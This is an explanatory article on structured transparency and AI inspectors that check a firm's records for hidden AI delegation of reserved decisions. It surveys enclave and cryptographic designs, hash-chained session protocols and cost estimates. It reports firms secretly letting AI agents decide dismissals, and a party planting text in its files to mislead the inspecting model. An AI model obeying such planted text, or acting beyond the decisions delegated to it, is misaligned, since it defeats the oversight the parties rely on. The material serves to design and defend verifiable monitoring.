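# Structured transparency and AI inspection of internal records: which guarantees an AI inspector can provide

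## What is structured transparency, and what would an AI inspector of records be asked to do?

Structured transparency is an approach to handling sensitive information that gives a chosen party a chosen fact without revealing the information around it. For example, a secret ballot lets the public learn the vote count without learning how any particular person voted. Similarly, a bomb-sniffing dog lets its handler find out whether a bag is safe without learning anything else about the contents. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020, revised 2024) uses both examples in setting out the general framework. Trask, Bluemke and their colleagues worked at the University of Oxford and at OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software.

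Trask and colleagues say a system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces rules, fixed in advance, about who may know what, when they may know it, and what they may do with the knowledge. The definition does not require the rules to be good. They distinguish ends (which flow of information is desirable) from means (how to enforce it) and write almost entirely about means. They acknowledge that a company could train an algorithm on its users' online activity in perfectly encrypted form and then use the results to manipulate those users, with every privacy tool working as designed.

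The name "structured transparency" came from Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology. Much of the thinking about its goals goes back to the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who argues in her framework of "contextual integrity" that people care mainly about whether information flows appropriately for its setting, and less about restricting access as such. A patient who tells a doctor about heavy drinking expects the doctor to tell a specialist, but telling the patient's employer would be a breach, even if the employer kept it confidential.

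### What goes wrong when people simply share

Anyone who receives a piece of information can copy it, pass it on, or use it for something else. Misuse may lead to legal penalties or a damaged reputation, but nothing technical prevents it. This is the copy problem, and Trask and colleagues concede that nobody can ever fully solve it. The practical remedy is to let fewer people see the information.

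The bundling problem is that people can rarely share one fact without revealing others. A driver's licence shown at a bar proves that the customer is old enough to drink, but it also displays a name, an address and a height. Cutting out the date of birth and showing only that piece would protect the other details, but no bartender would accept it, because the rest of the card makes the date believable. Similarly, when police use surveillance video to show that a suspect was in a certain place, they also get footage of everyone else who was there.

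Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023) added the edit problem when they applied the framework to AI in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*. Whoever stores information can alter it before passing it on, and the recipient cannot tell. Their example is a customer who receives an AI model that has passed an audit and wants to know that nobody has changed it since.

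People usually deal with these problems by bringing in a trusted third party, such as an auditor, who looks at everything and reports back. This creates the recursive oversight problem. The auditor knows more than anyone else involved and could misuse that knowledge, so somebody has to watch the auditor, and somebody else has to watch that person.

### The five guarantees

Trask and colleagues split structured transparency into five guarantees and illustrate all of them with a posted letter.

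Input privacy means that people can process information without seeing it or revealing it to anyone else. The envelope provides this for the letter, because the postal service can sort and deliver it without reading the contents. Under the ICO's *Privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs)* (2023), guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the processor also must not see intermediate results or work out the inputs from side clues such as how long a query took.

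Output privacy means that the recipient of a result cannot use it to infer other facts about the inputs. The letter-writer achieves it by leaving out whatever the reader should not learn or deduce. It is easy to confuse with input privacy. *Structured Transparency*, a set of OpenMined course notes, distinguishes the two with an example in which a postman delivers a letter to his mother, who reads it aloud to him. Input privacy has not failed, because the postman carried the letter without seeing inside and the information flow ended on delivery. If the writer objects to what the postman now knows, the problem is what the letter contained and who received it.

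Input verification assures the recipient that information comes from the claimed source and is unaltered, as the signature on a letter does. Output verification assures the recipient that the result was produced in the agreed way and has the claimed properties. Its counterpart in the analogy is the wax seal, which shows that nobody tampered with the letter on its way. The analogy is weakest here, because the post office computes nothing and the seal does much the same job as the signature. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of verification can merge where little computation takes place. Their tax example shows the difference better, since an auditor verifies a process by checking that the money flowing from a company to its employees was handled according to the tax code.

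Flow governance is assurance about who can start, stop or change the flow. Trask and colleagues compare it to sending the letter in a safe whose combination only the recipient knows. A safety-deposit box that needs several keys may be a better comparison, because governance matters most when no single party should be able to act alone. OpenMined's *Structured Transparency Continued* explains that the other four guarantees would be worth little if anyone could change the flow.

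### Why privacy and verification pull against each other

Input and output privacy are enough for a diary, but most recipients also need a reason to believe what they receive, which usually means seeing more information. OpenMined calls the everyday method "internal consistency". People trust a banknote or an identity card because many details fit together in the expected way. This works only if the recipient sees the details, so it always reveals extra information, and a forger can still fake the details with enough effort. A tax auditor has the same problem on a larger scale, because finding fraud means going through the cash flows line by line.

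So hiding more of the inputs tends to remove something the recipient was relying on. Trask and colleagues think that newer cryptographic tools remove much of this trade-off. A bar customer could prove that an official registry lists them as over 18 without revealing their name or date of birth. An outside auditor could run an agreed fraud test on a company's books, learn only the result, and have proof that the test ran correctly.

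That is convincing for facts that a formula can check, such as whether someone is over 18 or whether a sum balances. It is much less convincing when the fact depends on reading and judgement. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) calls this the semantic gap, and contrasts proving that a + b = c with proving that a body of software implements the algorithm a paper describes. Checking whether a person really made a decision also requires reading and judgement, which is the reason to consider an AI system for the job.

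### Firms A and B

Suppose two rival lenders, A and B, agree that AI may advise on large loans and on dismissals but may not decide them. The agreement defines which decisions are reserved for people, a definition taken as given here. Each firm is willing to keep people in charge as long as the other does too, but each suspects that the other would gain speed and save money by cheating.

The cheating they worry about is hidden delegation, where a party lets an AI system make a decision that the agreement reserves for people and doesn't declare it. Suppose A's approval log shows a manager's name beside every dismissal. An email thread shows that one employee received the dismissal letter at nine in the morning, after an AI agent in the personnel department had drafted and sent it. The manager didn't click "approve" until eleven. A simple program that checks for a name in every row would miss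 this, and someone would have to compare the log with the emails to catch it.

Each quarter, an AI inspector reads 200,000 internal records of A, the inspected party: emails, tickets, approval logs and the logs of A's AI agents. B, the requesting party, may ask the inspector up to 40 questions, for example whether any reserved decision in the quarter lacked a person's approval. For each question, B receives one of four verdicts (true, false, unsure or error) and no explanation. The cap of 40 and the four verdicts match Rowstron's prototype. In the same quarter, the inspector can also read B's records and answer A's questions about them.

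Rivals have made similar bargains before, and Drexler's *Security without Dystopia* (2024) gives examples from the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union let each other fly surveillance aircraft over military sites, with limits on how often and with which cameras. They also accepted inspections of missile factories and left the contents of their silos open to satellite view. Each side revealed some narrow, sensitive information and kept the rest secret. Drexler's proposal for domestic security is close to the A and B arrangement. AI systems would read rich data inside a secure boundary and report only specific findings.

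Some information flows need only part of the framework. For household energy meters, Trask and colleagues judge that input privacy, output privacy and flow governance are enough, because nobody gains by feeding in false readings. Those three are not enough for A and B, because A has a motive to falsify its records, B has a motive to fish for trade secrets, and both have a motive to interfere with the inspector.

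| Guarantee | What it means for A and B | Who needs it most |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | No person or organisation outside A sees the records while the inspector reads them | A |
| Output privacy | B cannot work back from 40 verdicts to A's customers, staff or plans | A |
| Input verification | The records come from A's real systems, unaltered | B |
| Output verification | The agreed model, given the agreed questions and records, produced the verdicts | Both |
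| Flow governance | Neither firm alone can add a question, swap the model or call off the inspection | Both |

The inspector reads the records in full, so the arrangement satisfies input privacy (the first row) only if what the inspector reads goes nowhere else.

### Why not send a person?

Sending a human inspector is a plausible option. Accounting firms audit competing companies every year, and contracts, professional rules and the fear of lawsuits keep most of their staff discreet. A court can also question a human inspector and hold them liable, which it cannot do with a model.

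It fits this case badly, though. An inspector who has read A's emails about next year's pricing cannot choose to forget them. If the inspector works for B, A has in effect opened its files to its rival, and if the inspector works for A, B has little reason to believe the report. An independent firm avoids both of these problems, but it has other clients and its staff change jobs, so the recursive oversight problem returns.

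At one minute per record, reading 200,000 records takes about 3,300 hours. That is full-time work for six or seven people every quarter, each of whom would remember what they saw. Reading only a sample takes less labour but can easily miss rare evidence. If 20 of the records contain the evidence of hidden delegation, a random sample of 2,000 has only about an 18% chance of including at least one of them.

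In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible*, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) argue that a capable model can act as the trusted third party between people who do not trust each other. The model must keep no trace of what it has read, information must enter and leave only by agreed routes, and the model must be good enough at the task. In principle, a model can read everything and keep no trace of it, but the software and hardware around it have to wipe each session. In 2025, Shumailov and colleagues judged that existing systems could meet all these conditions only in part.

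### The tools around the model

An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a hardware-isolated part of a computer designed so that the computer's owner cannot read or alter its contents. Most phones use one to protect data such as the face template that unlocks the phone. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), recent AI chips have made enclaves practical for running AI models as well.

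B cannot see what somebody has loaded into an enclave in another firm's building, so isolation alone does not help B. With attestation, the chip signs a statement identifying the program running in the enclave, and B can check the signature from anywhere, as long as B trusts the chip's manufacturer.

A commitment is a short digital fingerprint (a hash) of some data, which fixes the content without revealing it. Changing a single letter in a file changes the fingerprint completely. If A gives B the fingerprint of its records on the last day of the quarter, A cannot swap in an altered set later without B noticing. If B might be able to guess the content and test the guess against the fingerprint, A adds a random number to the data before making the fingerprint.

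A digital signature ties a document to whoever holds a particular secret key, but it does not keep the document secret. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. According to the *digital signature* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, a signature establishes where a document came from and that nobody has altered it, and it prevents the signer from later denying having signed it.

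Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. A common method splits each number into shares. In OpenMined's example, 5 is split into −1 and 6, and two people each hold one share, so neither can work out the number alone. If both double their shares, they hold −2 and 12, which add up to 10, so they have doubled the number without either of them seeing it.

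A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that shows a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The usual standard, restated in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026), is that an honest prover with a true claim convinces the checker with high probability, while a dishonest prover with a false claim has only a small chance of doing so.

Differential privacy adds calibrated randomness so that a result barely depends on any single record. It guards against someone inferring a person's record by comparing results, which can work even when nobody sees the inputs. Suppose the average age of 1,000 students is 27, and a second survey that leaves out one student gives 26.98. Subtracting one total age from the other shows that the missing student is about 47. If every student first adds a random number to their age, the noise largely cancels out in the average, and the subtraction no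 longer reveals anyone's age.

None of these tools can by itself read an email thread and tell whether a manager decided a dismissal or merely clicked afterwards. That takes a model or a person. But the model cannot by itself show B which records it read, or that it was the agreed model. A and B therefore need to know which of the five guarantees the AI can supply, and which have to come from cryptography, special hardware, or institutions that both firms trust.

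## How would an inspection run from start to finish?

Together, the designs researchers published in 2025 and 2026 cover most of the steps A and B would need, but only some of them have working code.

### A model in place of the trusted third party

Shumailov and colleagues proposed the basic idea in January 2025 and called it a "trusted capable model environment". A model can stand in for the human auditor if it keeps no trace of what it reads, information moves only by agreed routes, and the model is trustworthy and good enough at the task.

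Reading A's emails does not change the model, so it retains nothing from them and cannot use last quarter's findings against A. The disadvantage for B is that the model cannot follow up an old suspicion unless both firms agree to give it its earlier verdicts.

The parties fix the routes in advance, and they must be able to verify that the inspection uses the agreed model, prompt and limits on inputs and outputs.

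Shumailov and colleagues illustrate a perfect version by imagining an open model in the form of a physical chip. Engineers X-ray the chip and compare the image with the blueprints. Its memory clears when the power goes off and a metal cage blocks radio signals, so the only thing that can get out is the model's answer, which must be a number from 1 to 10.

Their smallest example is the millionaires' problem, which the computer scientist Andrew Yao posed in 1982. Two people want to know who is richer without revealing how much either of them has. In the model version, they agree on four things:

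- a model, for example Gemma, an open model from Google
- a prompt telling it to answer "first" if the first number is bigger and "second" otherwise
- a rule that each input must be a 32-bit whole number
- a rule that only those two words may come out

A and B need the same four items. Here the input is A's records in an agreed format, and the permitted outputs are the four verdicts. Another of the paper's examples is even closer to A and B's case. A regulator wants to know whether a business stores its users' private data insecurely, and the business wants to protect its secrets. The model gets read-only access to the code and the database and can answer only YES or NO. If it answers YES, both sides receive an alert.

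Cryptographers can already solve the millionaires' problem, so Shumailov and colleagues compare the model with the two main cryptographic methods.

| | Capable model in a sealed environment | Secure multi-party computation | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suits | Loosely defined tasks on unstructured data | A precise function of several parties' data | One party convincing others of a precise statement |
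| Relies on | The model's ability and trustworthiness | Mathematical assumptions, or parties not colluding | Mathematical guarantees |
| Computing cost | Running the model | Grows with the size of the circuit | Grows with the size of the circuit |

The circuit is the network of simple logical operations that expresses the question. For some questions, the circuit is small. Suppose two companies want to know how many customer age bands they both target. Each writes its bands as a row of ones and zeros, such as 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, and the circuit counts the positions where both rows have a one. Cryptography probably takes less computation than a model for a question like this.

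Nobody can write a small circuit to determine whether a manager decided on a dismissal or only clicked to approve it afterwards, so the fallback is to run an entire language model under cryptographic protection. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) gives the reported time for this as hundreds of seconds per token (a word or piece of a word). At 200 seconds per token, a 500-token answer would take about 28 hours.

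The parties give up mathematical proof when they use a model. Shumailov and colleagues concede that a model's guarantees are "heuristic" and therefore weaker. They think part of this gap is permanent, because nobody can exactly translate a question in ordinary language into a mathematical function.

They also tried a model on a task that suits cryptography better. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a lightweight Google model, a thousand random networks of 5 to 25 points and asked whether a proposed colouring of each used three colours without giving two connected points the same one. The model was right only 35% of the time and recognised 14% of the valid colourings. Models have improved enormously since then, but it is still useful to know that the model more often succeeded in writing a correct program to check a colouring than in checking it directly. For A and B, this suggests using ordinary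 code for counting and for comparing timestamps, and the model for the parts that need reading.

Apart from that test, the trusted capable model environment was a proposal, and Duddu and He point out that it gave no concrete details for building one.

### One session, step by step

Rowstron's Agentic Witnessing, from April 2026, is a detailed protocol with three agents. In the case of A and B, B's agent wants answers, A's agent holds the records, and the inspector sits between them in an enclave. Rowstron calls them the Verifier, the Prover and the Auditor. A session would go like this:

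1. A's agent issues a ticket. The ticket sets a one-time number, which stops anyone from replaying an old session, and a limit on how many questions B may ask. The protocol also caps how often the inspector may call for files, and it sets a minimum number of steps before an answer so that a lazy inspector cannot simply guess.

2. A's agent computes a fingerprint of every file and gives the inspector the list. The file names can stay hidden. If a file later fails to match, the inspector aborts the session.

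3. B's agent breaks B's real question into small ones with a true or false answer. To find out whether A delegated any dismissals to AI, it might ask whether the approval log names a person for every dismissal. It might then ask whether any dismissal letter went out before the approval. The answer to one question can shape the next.

4. The inspector looks for the answer. It has no free run of A's systems, only a few tools for searching the files and opening them. It calls these through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to outside software. To catch the dismissal letter that went out at nine, it would search for dismissal letters, open the email thread, find the matching row in the log and compare the times. If A's agent leaves a file out of the search results and the inspector later asks for that same file, the inspector can tell that the search should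 have returned it, and it stops with an error.

5. A separate layer of code lets through nothing but one of the four verdicts.

6. Throughout the session, the inspector keeps a running hash chain. The chain starts from the list of file fingerprints, and each new link is the fingerprint of the previous link joined to the latest request and reply: H_i = Hash(H_{i−1} ‖ q_i ‖ a_i). Changing or dropping any entry changes every later link, so the final value pins down the whole session.

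7. The inspector signs the final value, and A must countersign it before the inspector issues a public certificate. The certificate ties the verdicts to the records and to the enclave hardware without showing the records. A also gets an encrypted private report, which it can use later, for example in court, to show that it played its part correctly.

If A planted text in its files to mislead the inspector, A has now countersigned a session record that contains that text. Rowstron compares the threat of later discovery to a sword of Damocles, but the planted text may still mislead the inspector during the session. A can also refuse to sign, which leaves B without a certificate, so the agreement would have to treat a missing signature as a failed inspection.

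Rowstron ran the protocol on the published code of 21 computer science papers and asked five broad questions about each. An inspection took 20 to 85 minutes, nearly all of it spent waiting for the model. Settling the five broad questions took an average of 38 small ones. At that rate, B's 40 verdicts a quarter would be enough for only about five broad questions.

Coverage is a bigger problem for A and B. In these tests the inspector averaged about 600 tool calls per codebase. A has 200,000 records, so even if every call opened a new one, 600 calls would reach only 0.3% of them. Searching works well when the inspector has somewhere to start, such as a row in the approval log, but it is a poor way to find a loan that an AI agent approved and nobody logged.

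Duddu and He built a proof of concept in which the model reads all the records, one at a time. For each question, the model keeps a running note, adds to it when a record is relevant, and answers from the note at the end. They chose this method for privacy. If the model opened only some files, someone who could see which ones could learn about both the question and the data.

It would also solve the coverage problem for A and B, but forty questions over 200,000 records would take eight million readings a quarter unless the model handled several questions in one pass. The note would also have to still mention a letter sent at nine when the model reached the record of the manager's click at eleven, which may be thousands of records later.

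### Inside the enclave or outside it

Rowstron describes two places where the inspector's model can run. In local mode, a small open model (the example is Llama-8B) runs entirely inside the enclave, and the text it reads never leaves. In remote mode, the inspector sends what it reads over an encrypted connection to a frontier model, such as GPT-5.1 or Gemini 3, because larger models are better at the job.

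Remote mode gives up strict input privacy, since the company running the frontier model receives A's emails. Rowstron would let A supply its own account with that company, so that any confidentiality contract A already has would cover the traffic, and calls this a significant compromise. A may not mind much if it already sends its emails to the same provider every day. B's worry is that the enclave can attest to the program that sends the request but not to the model that answers, which runs elsewhere.

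All of Rowstron's published tests used remote mode, with Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The agents, the file tools, the four-word filter and the hash chain exist as working code, but Rowstron emulated the enclave and its attestation because the test computer lacked the necessary hardware. Rowstron expected frontier providers to offer their models inside enclaves soon.

### Signing the plan before anyone asks anything

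In Rowstron's protocol, B's agent chooses its questions as it goes, and A controls only how many it asks. Rowstron mentions letting A approve each question as a possible extension. In Rinberg's *Auditor in a box* (2026), both parties first sign a plan that fixes the inputs, every step of the computation and the outputs. They then send their encrypted private data straight to the enclave, which runs only the signed plan.

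Rinberg compares this to negotiating a contract, where one side drafts, the other edits, and they go back and forth. The plan itself is a graph, in which the output of one step feeds into the next. Each step is either a piece of Python code, which both parties sign word for word, or a call to a named open model with written rules for its answer. The steps fall into three stages, and for A and B they might look like this:

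- In the input stage, a model checks B's question against the agreement and returns VALID or INVALID. A question about whether any reserved dismissal lacked a person's approval would pass. A question about whether A dismissed more than 50 people in its mortgage team would fail, and the enclave would never run it.
- In the query stage, a model goes through all 200,000 records and notes each reserved decision, who or what made it, and when. A short program then groups the notes by decision and compares the times.
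- In the output stage, code turns the result into one of the four verdicts and blocks everything else.

In Rinberg's example plan, the output stage scans for personal data and for figures that cover too few people, and a model then checks the result against the policy. The output could be as small as a single yes or no, so one run would release at most one bit of information. Because the last filter can be ordinary code, this limit would hold even if the model inside misbehaved completely. By comparison, each of the 40 verdicts B gets has four possible values and so carries up to two bits.

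Rinberg says little about how a fixed plan limits B's follow-up questions. In Rowstron's protocol, B's agent can respond to a surprising verdict with a sharper question. If A and B sign every question in advance, B can't do this unless the plan also allows new questions within an agreed scope. The VALID or INVALID filter is one way to allow them, but it relies on a model to decide what the agreement covers.

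In the prototype's modest worked example, a user uploads a batch of her own chat messages, and an AI company may ask only what share of the conversations was about work. The enclave checks the question, sorts the conversations and releases only the totals, with no raw text or personal details and a minimum group size of three.

*Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* (Penchas, Rinberg and a collaborator, 2026) applies the same methods to a commercial problem. AI companies want to scan customers' chats for misuse, but some customers insist on "zero data retention", under which the company keeps no copy of their chats. Customers have reason to be wary, because a model that looks for bioweapons could just as easily look for political opinions, and the customer never sees the description of what it looks for. Under the proposed protocol, the enclave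 evaluates only queries within the signed scope, and changing the scope requires new signatures from both sides.

To make this possible, the company would store the chats only in encrypted form, under a key that never leaves the enclave in readable form. This is no longer zero retention, as Rinberg acknowledges. The AI company, which asks the questions, already has the customer's chats on its servers, whereas B has none of A's records, which gives A much more room to leave things out.

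Rinberg's prototype runs example plans from end to end in a real enclave, with an open model, and the code is public. It is not yet secure, because anyone can sign in to the demonstration as both parties and see each side's data. Nobody with a real motive to break the prototype has tried to, and a restart may erase the plans.

### Contesting a verdict

The inspector will eventually accuse A wrongly. Rinberg argues that a false accusation implies that exonerating evidence exists somewhere, so A should get some time to produce it. A can propose a small correction to the data, such as fixing a typo that triggered the accusation, or a second question whose answer would clear A.

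The enclave evaluates both kinds of appeal under signed prompts. This prevents the accused party from using an appeal to smuggle data out, and the other side from using one to widen the inspection. For example, if the manager had decided on the dismissal a day earlier and recorded this in a ticket that the inspector misread, A could ask for a second question about whether that ticket records the decision.

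Correcting the data doesn't suit A and B, because A has handed over fingerprints of its records so that it cannot change them afterwards. The two firms would need either to allow only second questions or to keep each original record and add the correction next to it.

The evidence that would clear A may also not be recorded anywhere, for instance if the manager phoned the personnel department. Rinberg expects the process to resolve basically any dispute, which seems too strong for decisions that people make by talking.

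A dishonest firm could also keep rewording its appeal until it was accepted. To discourage this, the enclave would write every appeal, accepted or rejected, to a public log that nobody can edit, with a short description of each accepted change. A long run of failed attempts would stand out from the occasional corrections expected of an honest firm. Because firms can appeal, Rinberg thinks the parties can make the inspector more sensitive, since a false alarm is easier to correct than a violation that nobody noticed. For A, more alarms would mean more appeals to prepare and more short summaries of its affairs in a public log.

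### Asking for records that seem to be missing

Rowstron's inspector can catch A withholding a file whose fingerprint is on the list, but it has no such check for files A never listed. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, a set of proposals from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, includes a more active kind of inspector.

In the sketch, two organisations jointly contract an AI auditor and specify the questions. The auditor reviews all of the inspected party's data and asks for anything that seems important and may be missing. For example, if a ticket refers to an email thread with the personnel department's AI agent, but the records don't include that thread, the auditor would ask the inspected party for it.

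Both organisations then get a report, and the auditor's servers delete the data. The report gives the auditor's conclusions and says how satisfied the auditor is that it had good access to the data and that nobody tried to distort its findings. B would value this information, since a clean verdict on incomplete records means little. But B would also learn much more about A from such a report than from four permitted words. As a compromise, the inspector could send its requests only to A and answer "unsure" whenever A fails to produce something important. A would still learn from each request what the inspector was looking for, so a dishonest firm could fabricate the missing thread.

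Forethought imagines the auditor mapping hypotheses and the evidence for each, and sending agents to search the data for more evidence. In more ambitious versions, the parties would rely on the hardware instead of trusting a third party, and robot inspectors might one day visit A's offices and interview the employees.

This process is a design sketch. Forethought considers confidential monitoring technologically difficult because the really useful versions may need very high reliability. It suggests narrower early uses, such as checking that a company in a lawsuit withheld only legally privileged documents, or showing investors that a firm is viable without revealing its detailed accounts. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, similarly warns that some mechanisms in that neighbouring field are not ready to implement and that others may prove undesirable on closer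 examination.

Forethought suggests a project that could start now: building a system to detect whether its environment is real or fake, and measuring how often it succeeds. An inspector of A's records would need that ability, because everything it reads comes through A.

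## Can the inspector read the records without anyone else seeing them?

A model can read the records in place of a person, but that doesn't hide them from whoever runs the computer. *Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré) points out that the model works on plain text even inside an enclave. On an ordinary server, an engineer with full control of the machine could copy A's emails out of memory while the model was reading them.

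The model still solves part of the problem, because the software can clear its memory after each session, which is impossible with a human inspector. It has to clear the KV cache too, the intermediate results a model stores as it reads, because researchers have reconstructed users' prompts from it. *OpenPcc* (2026), an open-source design for running models privately, therefore wipes the cache, the decrypted text and the keys for each request before the answer leaves the machine.

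Shumailov and colleagues warned that NVIDIA's H100 and H200 chips had no built-in way to guarantee that no data remained from the previous user, so operators had to switch the power off and on between users. That would be expensive for a busy cloud service, but A and B could do it easily because they run only one inspection a quarter.

The model can also report one fact from a record without revealing the rest. The email thread about a dismissal may mention the employee's illness and the manager's opinion of three colleagues, and B needs none of that. An inspector that reads the whole thread can also notice things B didn't think to ask about. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025), an economic study of how to sell secrets, illustrates why this matters. In its example, a buyer who wants a forklift asks only for proof that the product can lift 10,000 pounds on little fuel, and gets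 an elephant. B could make the same mistake by asking only whether the log names a manager for every dismissal.

To stop the computer's operator from reading the plain text, A and B can either use cryptography to keep it off the computer or lock the computer so that the operator can't look inside.

### Running the model on encrypted records

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with numbers it cannot read. As a simplified example, suppose A hides the number 5 by adding a secret 100 and sends 105 to a server. The server doubles it and returns 210. A subtracts 200, because the secret was doubled too, and gets 10. Real schemes are much harder to break and let the server both add and multiply hidden numbers, which covers most of what a language model does.

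The remaining steps cause trouble. One of them, softmax, turns a list of scores into proportions and needs exponentials and division. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, replace these steps with polynomials that stay close to the true curve. To keep the error below τ, a polynomial of degree

d ≥ h (C/τ)^(1/s)

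is enough, where h is half the width of the range of inputs, and C and s describe how smooth the curve is. Doubling the range therefore doubles this degree. Higher degrees need more multiplications in a row, and after a certain number the computer has to refresh the encrypted numbers in a slow step called bootstrapping. A few unusually large values inside the model can slow down the whole calculation, so much of the engineering goes into shrinking them.

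In secure multi-party computation, each computer holds only a share of every number. Multiplying by the model's weights adds fairly little overhead, but steps such as softmax take several rounds of messages between the computers. In *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, a review of 62 systems that run models under cryptographic protection, Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) describe these steps as the main source of overhead under both methods.

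Neither method fits A and B well. In 55 of the 62 systems, the designers assume that every participant follows the protocol and at most tries to see the others' private data. Only four allow for participants who cheat, as A and B suspect each other of doing.

Homomorphic encryption also requires deciding who holds the key. In the system Fan and colleagues built, whoever encrypts the text also decrypts the answer. If A holds the key, only A can read the verdict, and B has to trust A to report it accurately. If B holds the key, B can decrypt the records. The two firms would need to split the key so that decryption took both of them, and use it only on verdicts.

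### What 200,000 records would cost

Duddu and He cite a figure of about five minutes per token for running a 7-billion-parameter model under multi-party computation. The figure comes from PUMA, a 2023 system that splits the work among three computers. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), PUMA assumes that all three follow the protocol. At that speed, an inspector that read each of A's 200,000 records and produced one token about it, such as "true" or "false", would take about 1.9 years.

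Duddu and He also timed models of 7 to 9 billion parameters inside an enclave with one H100. The fastest took 1.9 seconds per question, or 0.26 seconds per question when it handled eight at once. At the batched speed, 200,000 records would take about 15 hours at one question each.

Both totals assume records about as long as the short passages in Duddu and He's tests. The 15 hours also leave out a second model that takes 8.6 seconds to check each answer for leaks. A and B would need such a check only on what leaves the enclave, and limiting that output to a short list of permitted verdicts would prevent most leaks. The comparison understates cryptography's disadvantage, since the five minutes covers a single token and the 0.26 seconds covers a whole short answer.

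Faster cryptographic results appeared in 2026. Fan and colleagues ran Meta's open model Llama-3-8B on 128 encrypted tokens in 366 seconds on one H100 GPU, compared with 1,652 seconds for an older method on the same hardware. In November, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported 94.5 seconds for an input of the same length, also on one H100.

SIGMA, a 2024 system in the review by Das and colleagues, takes about 23 seconds for a single token. It is that fast only because a separate dealer prepares one-time keys beforehand, and each query uses up about 255 gigabytes of them.

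| Method | Time per record | 200,000 records | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-party computation (PUMA), cited by Duddu and He | about 5 minutes | 1.9 years | Three computers that follow the protocol and don't pool their shares |
| Two-party computation with one-time keys (SIGMA), reviewed by Das and colleagues | 23 seconds | 53 days | A trusted dealer and about 51 petabytes of keys |
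| Homomorphic encryption, Fan and colleagues | 366 seconds | 2.3 years | Records of 128 tokens, one H100 |
| Homomorphic encryption, You and colleagues | 94.5 seconds | 7 months | Records of 128 tokens, one H100 |
| Enclave, Duddu and He | 0.26 seconds | 15 hours | Trust in the hardware, one H100 |

These totals are accurate only to an order of magnitude. Das and colleagues checked all 1,891 pairs of their 62 systems and found only one pair with directly comparable published results.

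The total times fall if several chips split the records. With the software of You and colleagues, eight H100s, each processing a separate share, would finish in about 27 days, well within a quarter. So the 1.9-year figure is no longer a reason to rule out cryptography for this job.

But 128 tokens is only about 100 words, and many email threads are much longer. If processing time grows in proportion to length, records of 1,000 tokens would take those eight chips about seven months. In an enclave, *OpenPcc* produced the first token for a batch of 64 prompts of 1,024 tokens in a median of about 2.7 seconds. At roughly that pace, a single chip would process all of A's records in a few hours.

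Model size is a harder limit. According to Das and colleagues, the largest model run under conventional cryptographic protection has stayed at 13 billion parameters since 2024, while the largest public models have passed a trillion. They project that a 70-billion-parameter model would need between two minutes and several hours per token. An 8-billion-parameter inspector may well miss the difference between a manager who decided on a dismissal and one who clicked "approve" afterwards.

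For now, cryptography looks most useful for small sets of very sensitive records. Processing 2,000 short records this way would take about two days on one H100, though a random sample of that size would probably miss rare evidence. The big advantage over enclaves is that A would not have to trust the machine's maker or owner to keep its records secret.

### Reading inside an enclave

In an enclave, the processor encrypts the protected program's memory with keys that the rest of the machine can't access, so the machine's operator can copy that memory but can't read it. The hardware also detects attempts to alter the memory.

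Large models need graphics chips (GPUs), so the protection has to cover them too. NVIDIA's H100 has a confidential mode that encrypts all data passing between the processor and the GPU. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips also encrypt the links between GPUs, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). This lets A and B use a model too big for one chip.

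Inside the boundary, the model computes on unencrypted data at normal speed, and only moving data across the boundary takes extra time. In the *OpenPcc* tests with Llama-3-8B, the median delay before the first token rose by 6.7% and the rate of later tokens fell by 3.8%. Biderman and colleagues measured a slowdown of 28.5% for the smallest model they tried, with 3 billion parameters, 4.6% for an 8-billion-parameter model and under 1% for a 32-billion one. Larger models, which make better inspectors, slow down less because they do more computation for each piece of data they move.

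Biderman and colleagues also found that the slowdown grows when the model handles 32 or more requests at once, which is how A and B would run a bulk job. The *OpenPcc* tests showed almost no slowdown at 64 long requests. The two teams used different software and baselines, but the inspection would take hours under either result.

In tests in *SpliTEE* (2026), a model inside an enclave on the main processor ran about 14 times slower than on an unprotected GPU. Without the enclave, it was still about 13 times slower on that processor, so nearly all of the slowdown came from giving up the GPU.

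The software inside the boundary matters as much as the encryption. Biderman and colleagues admit that their demonstration required trust in Microsoft, because it ran on Microsoft's cloud with code that outsiders couldn't inspect. The *OpenPcc* design removes every way for an administrator to log in while the machine runs.

*OpenPcc* describes the GPU's own memory as encrypted, but Shumailov and colleagues wrote that the H100 and H200 do not keep their memory confidential in the way processors do. A should settle this with an independent test before it hands over its emails.

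### Which records the inspector opens

Even if the encryption is perfect, the machine's operator may see which encrypted records the enclave fetches. If the inspector opens a few personnel files from March and little else, an operator who knows how A stores its files can guess that B asked about dismissals that month. This tells A what B is investigating if A runs the machine, or tells an outside operator which of A's records matter.

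Duddu and He measured this leak by letting an observer see only which records the system had opened and guess which one held the answer. With ordinary search, which opens the few records most similar to the query, the observer guessed right 63% of the time. When the model read every record in a fixed order, as in the proof of concept described earlier, the observer guessed right 5% of the time, which they treat as chance.

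Duddu and He closed a related gap by making every answer the same length, since a longer answer takes longer to write and the operator can time it. The model's notes on each record can still vary in length, a problem they leave for later work.

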